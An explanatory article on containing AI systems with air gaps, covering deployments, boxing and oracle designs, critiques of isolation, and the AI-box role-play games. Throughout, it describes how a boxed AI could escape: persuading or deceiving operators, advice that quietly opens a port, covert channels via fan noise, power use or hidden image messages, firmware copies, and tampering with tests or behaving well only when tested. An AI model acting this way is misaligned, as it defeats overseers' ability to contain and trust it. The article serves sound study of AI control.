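# Air-gapped AI and the risk that people connect it to the internet

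## What an air gap is and what still crosses it

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from every outside network. Armed forces, stock exchanges and operators of nuclear plants use air gaps to protect machines that an attack over the internet could cripple. Since 2024, vendors have also supplied air-gapped AI systems to governments. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI have proposed using air gaps to contain systems whose behaviour nobody yet trusts. Their proposal assumes that a system with no connection can do little to the world beyond its own machines. But people still type questions into such a system, read its replies and carry files in and out. One of them might connect it to the internet because the system persuaded or deceived them, because they had motives of their own, or because a connection was convenient.

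### The official definition

Under the US government's definition, two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and any logical connection between them (any path for data, whatever carries it) is not automated. Data crosses "only manually, under human control". The definition comes from the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems (2015), which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers.

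The committee took this wording from Shirey (2007), *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, which gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk across to move data between them. Shirey refers the reader to "sneaker net", the trade's joking name for carrying data between computers on foot, and contrasts an air gap with a gateway, a machine that passes traffic between networks automatically. The definition is widely used but not binding on everyone. NIST's *Glossary*, a compilation by the US standards institute that draws on the committee's terms, includes a warning against treating its entries as official for any particular industry.

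On this definition, an air gap removes the automatic links, so data crosses only when people carry it. The protection therefore depends on what those people agree to carry and how well they check it first.

The wording mentions physical connections but not wireless ones, so a computer with no cable but a working Wi-Fi card might seem to qualify as air-gapped. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group that sets rules for website certificates, discussed this in 2022. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to Ben Wilson's proposal to add the words "or wirelessly". The second condition arguably covers the case already, since a Wi-Fi link moves data without anyone transferring it by hand. In practice, administrators disable or remove the wireless card.

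Researchers have also extracted data from isolated computers using sound, heat and radio signals. In one 2014 demonstration, a nearby mobile phone received the data. These methods generally need a receiver within range, which usually means someone has brought one in.

Vendors use the term more loosely than the government does. IBM's *What is an air gap?* distinguishes physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and rates the logical and cloud versions as easier to keep up to date but less secure. Only physical separation fits the government's definition, and only that sense matters when asking whether a person could undo the gap.

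### Sandboxes and firewalls

Two other arrangements often go under the name of isolation, and both leave the wire in place.

The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines a sandbox as a restricted environment for running programs, which keeps suspect software away from any resource it has no permission to use. The web browser Chrome has one. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes how this kind works: the browser starts a process, then signals the operating system to switch off most of the functions a program could normally call, before any risky code runs. The computer stays online throughout, and the barrier is software, which has bugs. In every major sandboxing or virtualisation product the paper examined, a critical vulnerability had been discovered within the previous two years.

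A firewalled network is connected to the outside through a device that passes some traffic and blocks the rest. According to the security vendor OPSWAT, firewalls separate parts of a network with software, while an air gap removes the connection altogether. A hospital might use a firewall so that only the radiology department's computers can reach its scanners. If an administrator mistypes one rule, the scanners may be reachable from anywhere. To bridge an air gap by mistake, someone would have to plug in a cable, a drive or a phone.

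The three therefore fail in different ways. A clever enough program might break out of a sandbox without human help, but to cross an air gap it would ordinarily need someone to help it, knowingly or not. This difference matters for interpreting the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Two directions of protection

People usually build air gaps for secrecy, to keep outsiders from getting the data through a break-in or a leak. Less often, they build them for containment, to keep the system on the machine from reaching the outside world.

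Physically disconnecting a network works equally well for protecting secrets and for containing an AI system, but the two purposes require different checks on what crosses the gap. On classified networks, staff can generally move a file to a more secret network with few checks, while moving it to a less secret one requires a strict review to make sure it contains no secrets. Suppose an AI system on the more secret network writes a page of advice on how to rearrange a laboratory's computers, and staff want to move it to the less secret one. A reviewer looking only for secrets would find none and let it through. A reviewer concerned with containment would also want to know why the system recommended that arrangement and whether it leaves open a port that used to be closed.

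Inbound files also show that a site can follow excellent rules for secrecy and have hardly any for containment. People guarding secrets don't much mind if someone copies a staff directory or a negotiation textbook onto the secret side. But Babcock and colleagues list personal information about the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the machine's own hardware among the things that would help an AI system plan its escape.

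### Air-gapped AI in use, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for the US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the work took 18 months and that a Microsoft executive, William Chappell, called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. The agencies worried that secret data might leak or be stolen, so Microsoft made the model static. It could read files but not learn from them, so what one analyst typed could not appear later in a reply to another. In theory, about 10,000 people would have access.

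Other deployments followed. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and by August 2025 was running OpenAI's o3 model on it for national security research. Google sells a fully disconnected version of its cloud that runs on hardware at the customer's site. Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced that the Defense Department had authorised it for secret data, adding to its existing accreditation for top secret. Google markets its Gemini models on this product to organisations that must keep their data on their own premises. By April 2026 the product also included agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes them as running entirely inside the customer's boundary and gives control over data as the reason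 to buy.

The largest announcement came in May 2026, when the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names two security levels, Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Impact Level 6, the lower one, is for information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The department calls these networks "classified", not "air-gapped", and the terms mean different things. A classified network may connect many machines at many sites, and whether all of it meets the definition of an air gap depends on details that governments do not publish.

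A month later Palantir, a data-analysis company, began offering US agencies NVIDIA's open models for air-gapped use. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that agencies can train these models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Microsoft's model of two years before was static so that it would not learn from secret material. Such learning was now a selling point, presumably because the trained model would stay inside the gap too.

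All of these serve secrecy, and none of the announcements presents the gap as a protection against the model. That is reasonable for a vendor whose customers fear spies, but it makes these deployments weak evidence about containment. Babcock and colleagues expect that only a very small number of people would need to deal directly with a dangerous system, so a laboratory could screen and train each of them. Giving ten thousand analysts access is no problem for secrecy if all of them have clearance, but it is a problem for containment because a system could try to persuade any of them.

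### Boxed AI, oracles, operators and release

A boxed AI is an AI system that its builders keep isolated because they do not yet trust it. The box may be an air gap, a sandbox or both. Babcock and colleagues consider boxing in a laboratory, where physical disconnection is possible, and treat it as a temporary measure that lets researchers study a system while they work on making it safe to release. They think an air gap is not enough by itself, because it does not stop the system from tampering with its tests, the software that monitors it or the hardware it runs on. If the system corrupts its tests, its builders may approve its release. Babcock and colleagues would therefore add sandboxes and monitoring inside the gap.

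An oracle is a boxed AI that is only allowed to answer questions. It does not run programs on other machines or send messages of its own, but its designers decide how freely it may answer, and that decision has large consequences.

An operator is anyone who works with an isolated system and could connect it, alone or with others. This includes the researcher who uses the system and the technician who replaces failed disks and has never spoken to it.

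Release means giving the system internet access, or control of a machine that has it. The most obvious way is to plug in a network cable. An operator can also release the system by taking a program it wrote and running it on a connected laptop, if the program lets the system control the laptop or starts a copy of the system there. Running a program that only sorts a table would not release it. Babcock and colleagues warn that the act that releases an AI can look harmless or unrelated, particularly to people who do not understand what plugging something in would do.

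### An ordinary week at an air-gapped machine

In this invented but ordinary example, six researchers are testing an oracle on a small cluster of computers in a locked room. The computers are connected by cable only to each other. Nobody wants to release the system, and everyone follows the rules. The table lists what crosses the air gap from Monday to Friday.

| What crosses | Way | How it crosses | Does a person check it? |
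|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | In | Researchers type them at a terminal | Yes, by writing them; long pasted passages get a skim |
| Answers | Out | Researchers read them on the screen | Only by reading them, when they have already crossed |
| Result files and code | Out | On a portable drive | Partly: a virus scan and a quick look |
| Software updates | In | On a portable drive | Partly: someone confirms the source, and nobody reads the code |
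| Data sets | In | On a portable drive | Partly: someone looks at a sample |
| Manuals | In | On a portable drive | Rarely |
| Spare parts and a technician's laptop | In | By hand | Partly: identity and paperwork, seldom the chips |
| Failed parts | Out | By hand | Partly: staff wipe or destroy disks, and may forget other components |
| Electricity use | Out | Through the building's meter | No |
| What staff remember | Both | In their heads | No |

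Several of these rows describe routine steps in using commercial products. In the documentation for its disconnected cloud, Google instructs customers to download the software on a connected machine, carry it across on a hard drive or thumb drive, and bring the manuals for offline use. The hardware is delivered already built into racks. For the appliance version, Google's *Update and patch device* explains how to install updates from a laptop.

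The customer also checks each download against a checksum, a short number that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. A matching checksum shows that the file on the drive is the one Google published, but not that the file is safe. If an attacker had tampered with the software before publication, the numbers would still match. Malware can also arrive on a drive, as the Stuxnet worm did at an Iranian nuclear plant. Google cautions in a white paper on securing the product that physically isolated networks are not immune to threats.

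Data sets are hard to screen because they are large. Babcock and colleagues note that a researcher might accidentally hand over sensitive material buried in a larger collection. They suggest an automatic filter, but accept that the researcher would still decide what to share. An oracle given a few thousand office emails to practise summarising would learn who works in the building, who is unhappy there and who holds the keys.

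Outgoing files are hard to check because a person can inspect one and miss what is in it. Babcock and colleagues raise the possibility that a system could hide messages in images, or vary its computation to create a pattern in the record of its power use. They also worry that a system might store a dormant copy of itself in firmware, the built-in software of a device, which is why spare and failed parts matter. These scenarios are speculative. They would require a capable system and, in most cases, someone or something outside ready to pick up the message.

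The oracle's answers cross the air gap whenever someone reads them, which requires no speculative technique. If each of the six researchers reads 40 answers a day, at 300 words each, together they read 360,000 words in five days, about as much as three or four novels. The laboratory can at least require a second signature before files on the drive leave the room. It can't do the same for an answer on a screen, because whoever checks the answer has to read it, and by then it has already crossed the gap. A second reader would help catch bad advice but would also be one more person exposed to it.

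After the researchers go home on Thursday evening, one of them remembers a fix that the oracle suggested for a slow program and tries it on a laptop connected to the internet. The fix works, and a few lines of code that the oracle wrote are now running on a connected machine, even though the laboratory's log of drives and parts for that day is complete and correct. The oracle controls nothing on the laptop, so this is not a release.

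## The argument that an isolated AI is safe

Most of what crosses an air gap in a working week is as harmless as the code on the researcher's laptop, and people who trust isolation can fairly point to weeks like that one. Their argument has four premises, in which a route means any way for information or influence to pass between the system and the world outside:

1. An AI system can do harm only through a route.
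2. Its builders can close every route except its operators.
3. The operators will not open another route.
4. The system remains useful.

If the first three premises are true, the system cannot connect itself to the internet and nobody else connects it. The fourth gives builders a reason to run the system instead of leaving it switched off, which would also be safe.

Hardly anyone disputes that harm needs a route out of an isolated system. This is nearly true by definition, because a route can be a network cable, a screen or a researcher's memory. Operators are also a route, since they read the system's answers and act on them, so harm can pass through them even if the system is never connected to a network. For example, if an oracle designed a drug with a toxic effect that appeared only after ten years, and a company manufactured it, patients would die even though nobody had released the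 oracle. Isolation therefore makes the system safe only if operators refuse to open a route and also carry nothing dangerous out themselves. The second condition is much harder to meet, because a dangerous answer may look like a good one.

### Vinge's prisoner

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made an early case for isolation. According to *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would arrive soon and be a threat. But he thought people could surround them with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

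Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, over some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, one hour outside is about 114 years for the prisoner. If a master takes five minutes to read a note and type a reply, the prisoner has nine and a half years to prepare for it.

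Vinge's prisoner escapes by giving advice that is worth following and also happens to open the door, without threatening anyone or picking the lock. An AI could escape the same way by giving advice on rearranging a laboratory's computers that also leaves a port open. The operators could follow this advice without being corrupt or careless, and without being convinced that the system deserves its freedom.

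Vinge meant this prisoner as the easy case. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman" and doubted that speed mattered most. A dog's mind running for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight, and he thought a "strongly" superhuman mind might differ from ours as profoundly as ours differs from a dog's.

The number of years may matter less than it seems, because more time to think does not supply new information. A prisoner who receives one short note and reflects on it for a century still knows only what the note contained and what they knew before. The builders can also stop the computer between questions, or erase the system's memory after each answer, so that it does not have years in which to plan. Neither measure would help much against a system that understood the laboratory's network better than the staff did, because it could give the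 same advice after thinking for a minute.

### The leakproof singularity

In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his 2010 article, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "leakproof singularity" for the ideal of confining an AI system so that it cannot escape, at least in its early stages. A singularity here is a rapid rise in machine intelligence, as each generation of systems designs a smarter one. In 2010 he proposed creating such systems inside a simulated world, watching how they behave there, and giving them access to the real world only if they seem benign.

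He concluded that a perfect version was impossible, or at least pointless. A useful or interesting system must have some effect on people, if only because someone has to observe it, and those observers can let it out. If the system can talk to them, it can describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save. Even without a conversation, a system that had read human texts could model the observers' psychology and behave, inside its simulated world, in whatever way would lead them to release it.

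Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well as out. The builders would not communicate with the system or give it information about people, and they would remove as many clues as possible from the design of its world. Current language models do not meet this condition even before they are isolated, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. An air gap stops a model from looking up anything new about its operators, but the model keeps what it learned in training about how people reason, what they fear and how others have deceived them.

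He still thought the method was worth using on less capable systems, which would be less able to exploit their observers. He expected it to give people an initial period to study such systems without giving the systems control of anything.

### Closing the other routes

Computer scientists had studied a version of this problem since 1973, when Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program that handles confidential data from passing it on. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes Lampson's example. A customer gives private data to a service program, and the program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill. If the program calculates the bill, it can hide private data in the exact amount. A final digit of 1 might mean that the customer is close to bankruptcy, and a 2 might mean that the customer is not.

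In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) connected Lampson's problem to Chalmers's ideal and called the result the AI confinement problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence from doing harm while people still benefit from it. His later essay *The AI containment problem* explains the two kinds of channel that a designer has to worry about. Designers build legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, to carry information, while covert channels carry it although nobody intended them to. An AI system that controls its cooling fan, for example, could send Morse code by varying the fan's speed.

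Yampolskiy also lists Lampson's rules for confinement, one of which is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too. When an oracle's answer prompts an operator to act, the operator is in the position of the second program. Nobody proposes to confine the operators, so the rule is not followed when people act on the oracle's answers.

Lampson doubted that anyone could guarantee confinement in a system of even moderate complexity, because nobody could be sure of having found every channel. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, writing about oracles in 2012, judged that physical security was reasonably easy and that people were the weak point. These judgments are compatible because they concern different situations. Lampson's program shared a computer with other people's programs, and its owner could receive leaked data through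 the bill. An air-gapped cluster shares its hardware with nobody, and Morse code sent through fan noise still needs someone nearby to receive it. A laboratory that fears spies has to assume that someone is listening, but often this assumption is unnecessary if the laboratory fears only its own oracle.

That assumption is weaker if copies of the same model are running on the internet. Designers who cannot remove a channel usually narrow it so that fewer bits get out, but Schroeder de Witt argues that this need not limit the harm. Two capable AI systems share a great deal of common knowledge, so each may be able to work out, without prior agreement, which fact would do the most damage if it got out. A single bit is then enough to send that fact, such as whether a particular person has a particular diagnosis. He argues that narrowing the channel protects people only if the sender is incapable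 of strategy, the two systems know too little in common to settle on a message, or the channel is too narrow even for the most harmful fact.

The note is theoretical and concerns leaks of private data, not escapes. Still, two copies of one model on either side of an air gap would share nearly all their knowledge, which is the condition Schroeder de Witt worries about. The copy outside would also need a way to receive the bit, and distance and shielding can make that very difficult. Builders probably can't prove that they have closed every route, but they can make the remaining ones slow, short in range and useless without an accomplice. These measures don't apply to the screen, which operators have to read for the system to be useful.

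### The dispute over RAND's safeguards

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the US research organisation RAND, make the most optimistic recent case for barriers in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They object to the habit of treating superintelligence as all-powerful. Computation, information theory and physics limit what any machine can do, however clever, and the researchers hypothesise that engineers can build reliable safeguards based on those limits. They think many existing safeguards might be enough.

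They illustrate this with two people who exchange a secret message while an AI adversary tries to intercept it. The adversary learns to find stored encryption keys, so the pair move the keys offline. It grows more capable, so they add a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) and stronger encryption. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Someone who intercepts four letters encrypted this way cannot tell whether they stand for STAY or FLEE, because each word has a key that would produce those letters, and all keys are equally likely. More intelligence does not help, because the intercepted letters contain no evidence about which word was sent.

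Vermeer and Heitzenrater say that each layer of security makes an attack take more time and effort and raises the chance that someone notices, though they do not promise perfect security. They treat people as "side channels", meaning ways around the official protections, and hypothesise that persuasion is an unreliable attack because it may fail and give the attacker away. To make it even less reliable, they suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, or dividing a secret among them so that no single person can reveal it.

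Critics of the report answer that human attackers have already defeated most of these protections. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap, a person can open a Faraday cage from the outside, and anyone who holds an encryption key can be talked into handing it over. They add that hardening a country's infrastructure would take years, which may be too long if AI improves quickly, and that few governments see the need. They prefer the proposal to require several people, but are unsure that it could reduce the adversary's chance of success as much as the report suggests.

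The critics are right that a safeguard is no stronger than the people who maintain it. But Stuxnet is better evidence that careless handling of portable drives is dangerous than that physical limits fail. The RAND work is also hard to apply to a boxed AI for a more basic reason. In the example of the secret message, the adversary is outside and the two people want nothing from it, whereas an oracle's operators consult it every day because they want its answers. Encryption protects people from an eavesdropper, but it doesn't help them when they have to read and judge the adversary's own messages.

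### Relying on the operators

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists three dangers for the people who use an oracle: traps, social engineering and dependence on it. Dependence can develop without any ill intent. If staff let an oracle maintain their network for two years, they may no longer know enough about the network to judge the oracle's advice. The paper nevertheless rates oracles as strictly safer than AI systems that can act for themselves, and recommends further precautions.

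Requiring several people to approve a release is one such precaution, and it reduces the risk even if each person is just as easy to persuade. Suppose that ten operators work with a system, and that it has a one in ten chance of persuading any given operator to release it. If any operator can release it alone, the chance that at least one will do so is 65 per cent. If any three must act together, the chance of release falls to about 7 per cent. If three particular operators must all agree, it is one in a thousand.

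These figures assume that each operator decides independently, which is doubtful. An argument that works on one researcher will probably work on colleagues with the same training and worries. Once the system has persuaded one researcher, that person can try to persuade the others, who trust a colleague more than they trust the machine. Deception weakens the rule further, because three people may approve a software update as readily as one if it appears to have nothing to do with the network.

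Critics of AI boxing often cite Yudkowsky's role-plays, in which a person playing the AI talked a gatekeeper into releasing it. But even an operator who would never release the AI can do what it needs if their job is to carry out its plans.

### Safe but useless

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that it is easy to stop an AI from affecting the world. Its builders could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. The system would then be safe, but it could not cure cancer or invent anything, and those are the reasons for building it.

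Suppose that the builders let the AI talk to one person, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Alice, in the hope of obtaining technology that no human could have invented. To build it, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things that she does not fully understand, and the AI can then act in the physical world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a clever enough system could also manipulate her, but say that their argument does not depend on this. Even if Alice were immune to flattery, bribes and threats, she could still follow the AI's instructions because that is her job.

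Suppose the system gives a researcher a 200-step procedure for making a new enzyme. She understands 150 of the steps and can see that they are harmless. The other 50 are steps that human chemists had failed to find. She can't make the enzyme without them, so she has to trust the system if she goes ahead. The more a plan depends on knowledge that people lack, the less they can check it before acting.

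Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a company that kept its AI in a tight box would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor. Vinge made much the same argument in 1993 about building rules into a machine's mind. He said that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than its rivals, and that people would develop the rivals. Competition is a good reason to expect that few laboratories will box their systems, and most now connect them to the internet. But it has no bearing on whether a box would work for a laboratory that used one.

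The case of Alice is relevant to that, but it depends on useful answers being ones people cannot check. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds. Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find. If a system writes its proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, and a proof that passes is sound even if the system that found it is deceptive.

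An oracle is therefore safest when the questions are narrow, people can check the answers without trusting it, and they can undo the consequences of a mistake. A geometry proof fits this description well, but a new drug fits it poorly because trials take years and some injuries are permanent. Code is somewhere in between, because a test can confirm that a program sorts a list correctly without revealing what else the program does.

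### Yes-or-no answers

Designers can also restrict the form of the answers. Yampolskiy has suggested allowing an AI to reply only yes or no. Each reply then carries one bit of information, and every further reply doubles the number of messages the system could have sent. Ten replies can carry any of 1,024 messages, and twenty can carry any of 1,048,576.

A choice among a million possible messages conveys only about twenty bits, enough to spell any four letters. An ordinary 300-word answer carries about 1,500 bits, assuming roughly one bit per letter of English. The six researchers in the locked room read 1,200 answers in their week. If the oracle had answered every question with yes or no, it would have conveyed at most 1,200 bits in total, less than one of its ordinary answers.

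Limiting the AI's output to twenty bits protects strongly against persuasion, because twenty bits is too little for a persuasive speech. It protects less well against deception, because the person who asks the question supplies most of the meaning. If an operator asks whether it is safe to connect the system to the internet and intends to act on the answer, a false "yes", which takes only one bit, is enough to get the system released.

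The restriction also makes it slow to get designs out of the AI. A one-megabyte design file contains eight million bits, and each yes-or-no answer gives one bit. If the six researchers asked 240 questions a day between them, every day, they would need 91 years to extract the file. They would then have all of it, including anything dangerous.

Yampolskiy gives an example of a question he considers safe. Suppose scientists have two possible cures for cancer, equally likely to be right, and testing the wrong one first would delay the cure by three years. They ask the AI which to test first. The scientists could have picked either one by guessing, so the worst result is one they might have reached without the AI. The answer is only one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a group of experts could review the question before anyone asked it.

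The question is safe because the scientists have already found both treatments and decided that testing either is acceptable. This also limits the gain. Choosing by coin toss would cause an average delay of 18 months, so a perfect answer would save 18 months on average. That would still be worth a great deal to cancer patients, so even a tightly restricted oracle can be useful. But it could not tell the scientists about a third treatment that nobody had thought of, which is the sort of help people want from a superintelligence.

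### Containment for testing

A laboratory might isolate a system only to learn about it. But Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2016) point out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that testing may itself be dangerous if the system is at least as intelligent as a human.

They distinguish light, medium and heavy containment. Heavier containment gives more security but makes the work slower and more awkward, so it makes sense to match the container to the system. A laboratory might accept a software sandbox for a program that can barely write working code, but it would want an air gap with sandboxes inside it for one that finds security flaws better than the staff can.

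Testing largely avoids the problem of Alice. Researchers can give the system problems whose answers they already know, and learn how capable it is without building anything it designs. They can also give it chances to cheat and see whether it takes them. The results are useful even if none of the system's answers leave the room. They are less useful if the system can recognise a test, since it might behave well until its builders trusted it.

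Testing takes time, which several writers think is the main thing containment can provide. Yampolskiy thinks secure long-term confinement is unlikely, but hopes his measures would give researchers a little longer to find a permanent solution. He has also said that nobody should ever let such an AI out of its box. Chalmers is not sure he agrees, because someone will probably build an unconfined system anyway as technology progresses, and it would be better if the first one were benign. On his view, a laboratory with good evidence that its system is benign may do harm by keeping it confined while a worse one gets out elsewhere.

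Time to respond to a dangerous AI is more useful before its release than afterwards. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer considered how people might fight an AI that had already spread around the world, including by disrupting the internet or sending specialised AI programs to hunt it down. Disrupting the internet would damage essential services and probably miss some copies, while the specialised programs are speculative and might create new dangers. He concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to work reliably. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and do more research on containment methods.

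A year of isolation is valuable if researchers use it to learn how to make the system safe, but it achieves very little if they just wait while competitors build similar systems and connect them to the internet.

### What computability theory proves

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) appears to show that containment is mathematically impossible. The result is based on the halting problem, which is the problem of predicting whether a computer program will eventually finish or run for ever. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single program can do this correctly for every program and every input.

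Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a harm-checker, an imaginary program that reads any other program with its input and always reports correctly whether running it would harm people. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists.
2. Take any program, and call it T. Write a new program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and does not if T runs for ever.
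4. The harm-checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes.
5. T could be any program, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They call the machine containable if a control method stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. That method would need a perfect way to check for harm, so they conclude that nobody can compute a general solution to the containment problem.

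The proof is correct, but an air gap is not containment in this sense, because it blocks harmless actions along with harmful ones and nobody has to predict which are which. A locked door similarly keeps out burglars by keeping out everyone without a key. The proof itself depends on isolation. It requires that running T do no harm before the final step, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, is isolated from the external world. They object to complete isolation, such as putting the machine in a Faraday cage, because people would lose its enormous benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same practical objection, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

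The theorem does rule out a more attractive arrangement, in which a checking program lets every safe output through the gap and stops every dangerous one, but only if the checker must be right about every possible program. A laboratory could instead use a checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe. It could also impose a time limit, since the halting problem doesn't arise for a program that stops after a minute. Both policies would reject some harmless and useful code, which a cautious laboratory might accept.

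Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept a small rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful. The operators of an air-gapped AI make such judgements every time they decide which outputs to carry across the gap. If they approve 240 outputs a day, and one in every 10,000 that they approve is harmful, they will release a harmful one about every six weeks.

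## The AI-box experiment

Isolation protects people only if the operators refuse to release the system. Since 2002, people have tested whether operators would refuse by playing a game called the AI-box experiment. One player acts as an isolated AI and the other as its gatekeeper. They exchange typed messages, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI.

Yudkowsky devised the game to settle an argument he kept having. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents the argument as a conversation between someone who wants to seal an AI in hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, and a sceptic who thinks the box would fail. The sceptic says that a superhuman AI "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The other person replies that they could always just say no. The sceptic then offers to play the AI and to pay $10 if he fails.

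A game between two people can test whether people are right to think they could resist an AI's persuasion, though it cannot directly test the claim about superhuman minds. In a message the next day, Yudkowsky explained that various people planned to keep an AI boxed until it convinced them it was friendly, and could not imagine anything it might say that would convince them against their will. He wanted to show that they were wrong. If a human playing the AI can persuade such a person to release it, a much more persuasive AI presumably can too, but if the human fails, the AI might still succeed. A release is therefore stronger evidence than a refusal. A long series of refusals would still be informative, because it would mean that the danger depends on an AI being much more persuasive than people are.

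### The rules

The only rules the players agreed on before the first two games were to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wrote the other rules afterwards. He says he followed the AI player's rules in both games anyway, and wishes he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for the agreed time and may not ignore the screen. Otherwise the gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by arguing illogically, dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. A single gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI, and may not consult real friends during the game. The gatekeeper also can't win by setting conditions that nobody could simulate. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type "here it is", and both players treat the cure as real. The AI player decides the result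 of any test of the cure and any inspection of the AI's code.

The AI player may lie and use any kind of persuasion, however unethical, but may not bring in bribes or threats from outside the game. For example, the player can have the AI promise the gatekeeper anything within the game, but can't offer the gatekeeper $100 in real money.

A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count, nor does persuading them to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine or to give the AI a limited internet connection, although a real AI could use either to escape.

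The gatekeeper has the final say in any dispute about the rules and announces any release, so an AI player can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. Yudkowsky thought that obtaining this consent would itself be revealing.

### The games

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had kept him in the box. Other people later offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out, and he played three of them after checking that they could afford to lose the money. Carl Shulman let him out, but Russell Wallace and a player called D. Alex did not. Yudkowsky then stopped playing because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has revealed almost nothing about his method, except that it involved no especially clever trick.

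A player who writes as Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. The gatekeeper had treated the game as a battle of wits for bragging rights but still found it emotionally wrecking. Tuxedage then reported winning as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and as the AI against SoundLogic in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. For the SoundLogic game, Tuxedage tightened the rules so that the gatekeeper could not type "k" after every message or browse other websites.

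SoundLogic could not imagine what sort of argument might work, and agreed to play partly out of curiosity. When asked about the release afterwards, SoundLogic no longer stood by it and described having been in something like a phase that Tuxedage had induced. This matters for containment because an operator who later regretted releasing an AI would usually be too late to reverse it.

Many people then challenged Tuxedage, who accepted the two highest bids to find out whether the win had been luck. Tuxedage lost both games, one of them to Alexei, who had written beforehand that it was "not that hard to say no". Alexei's game cost $300 to play, with $750 due if Tuxedage won, and it lasted two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. By the end of 2013 Tuxedage claimed two more wins and gave a record of three wins and three losses, which adds up only if it excludes the game Tuxedage played as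 gatekeeper.

Justin Corwin played 26 games, far more than anyone else. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came to him, but Corwin approached people himself and set no time limit. According to AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, both men got out on "many - but not all - occasions", so Corwin's own success rate is unclear. One of Tuxedage's readers remembered what was apparently the same series, in which everyone released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian, who thought artificial intelligence immoral and would not discuss it past a certain point. The reader called this memory "extremely fallible". If it is right, Corwin did much better than Yudkowsky.

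*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) is the fullest recent account by a losing gatekeeper. Datawitch expected to win easily against anyone of roughly equal ability, but gave in after about four hours. The AI player was a housemate, Ra, typing from another room. They staked no money because $20 meant nothing to Datawitch, a well-off software engineer.

AI players have published losses too. Garret, a critic of the experiment, thought of an approach that might work, tried it and lost. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* reports that the AI player's new strategy failed against a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil.

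### How much the results show

Yudkowsky rightly calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three releases in five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. He would win three or more games about one time in forty if the true rate were 15 per cent, and three or fewer about as often if it were 95 per cent.

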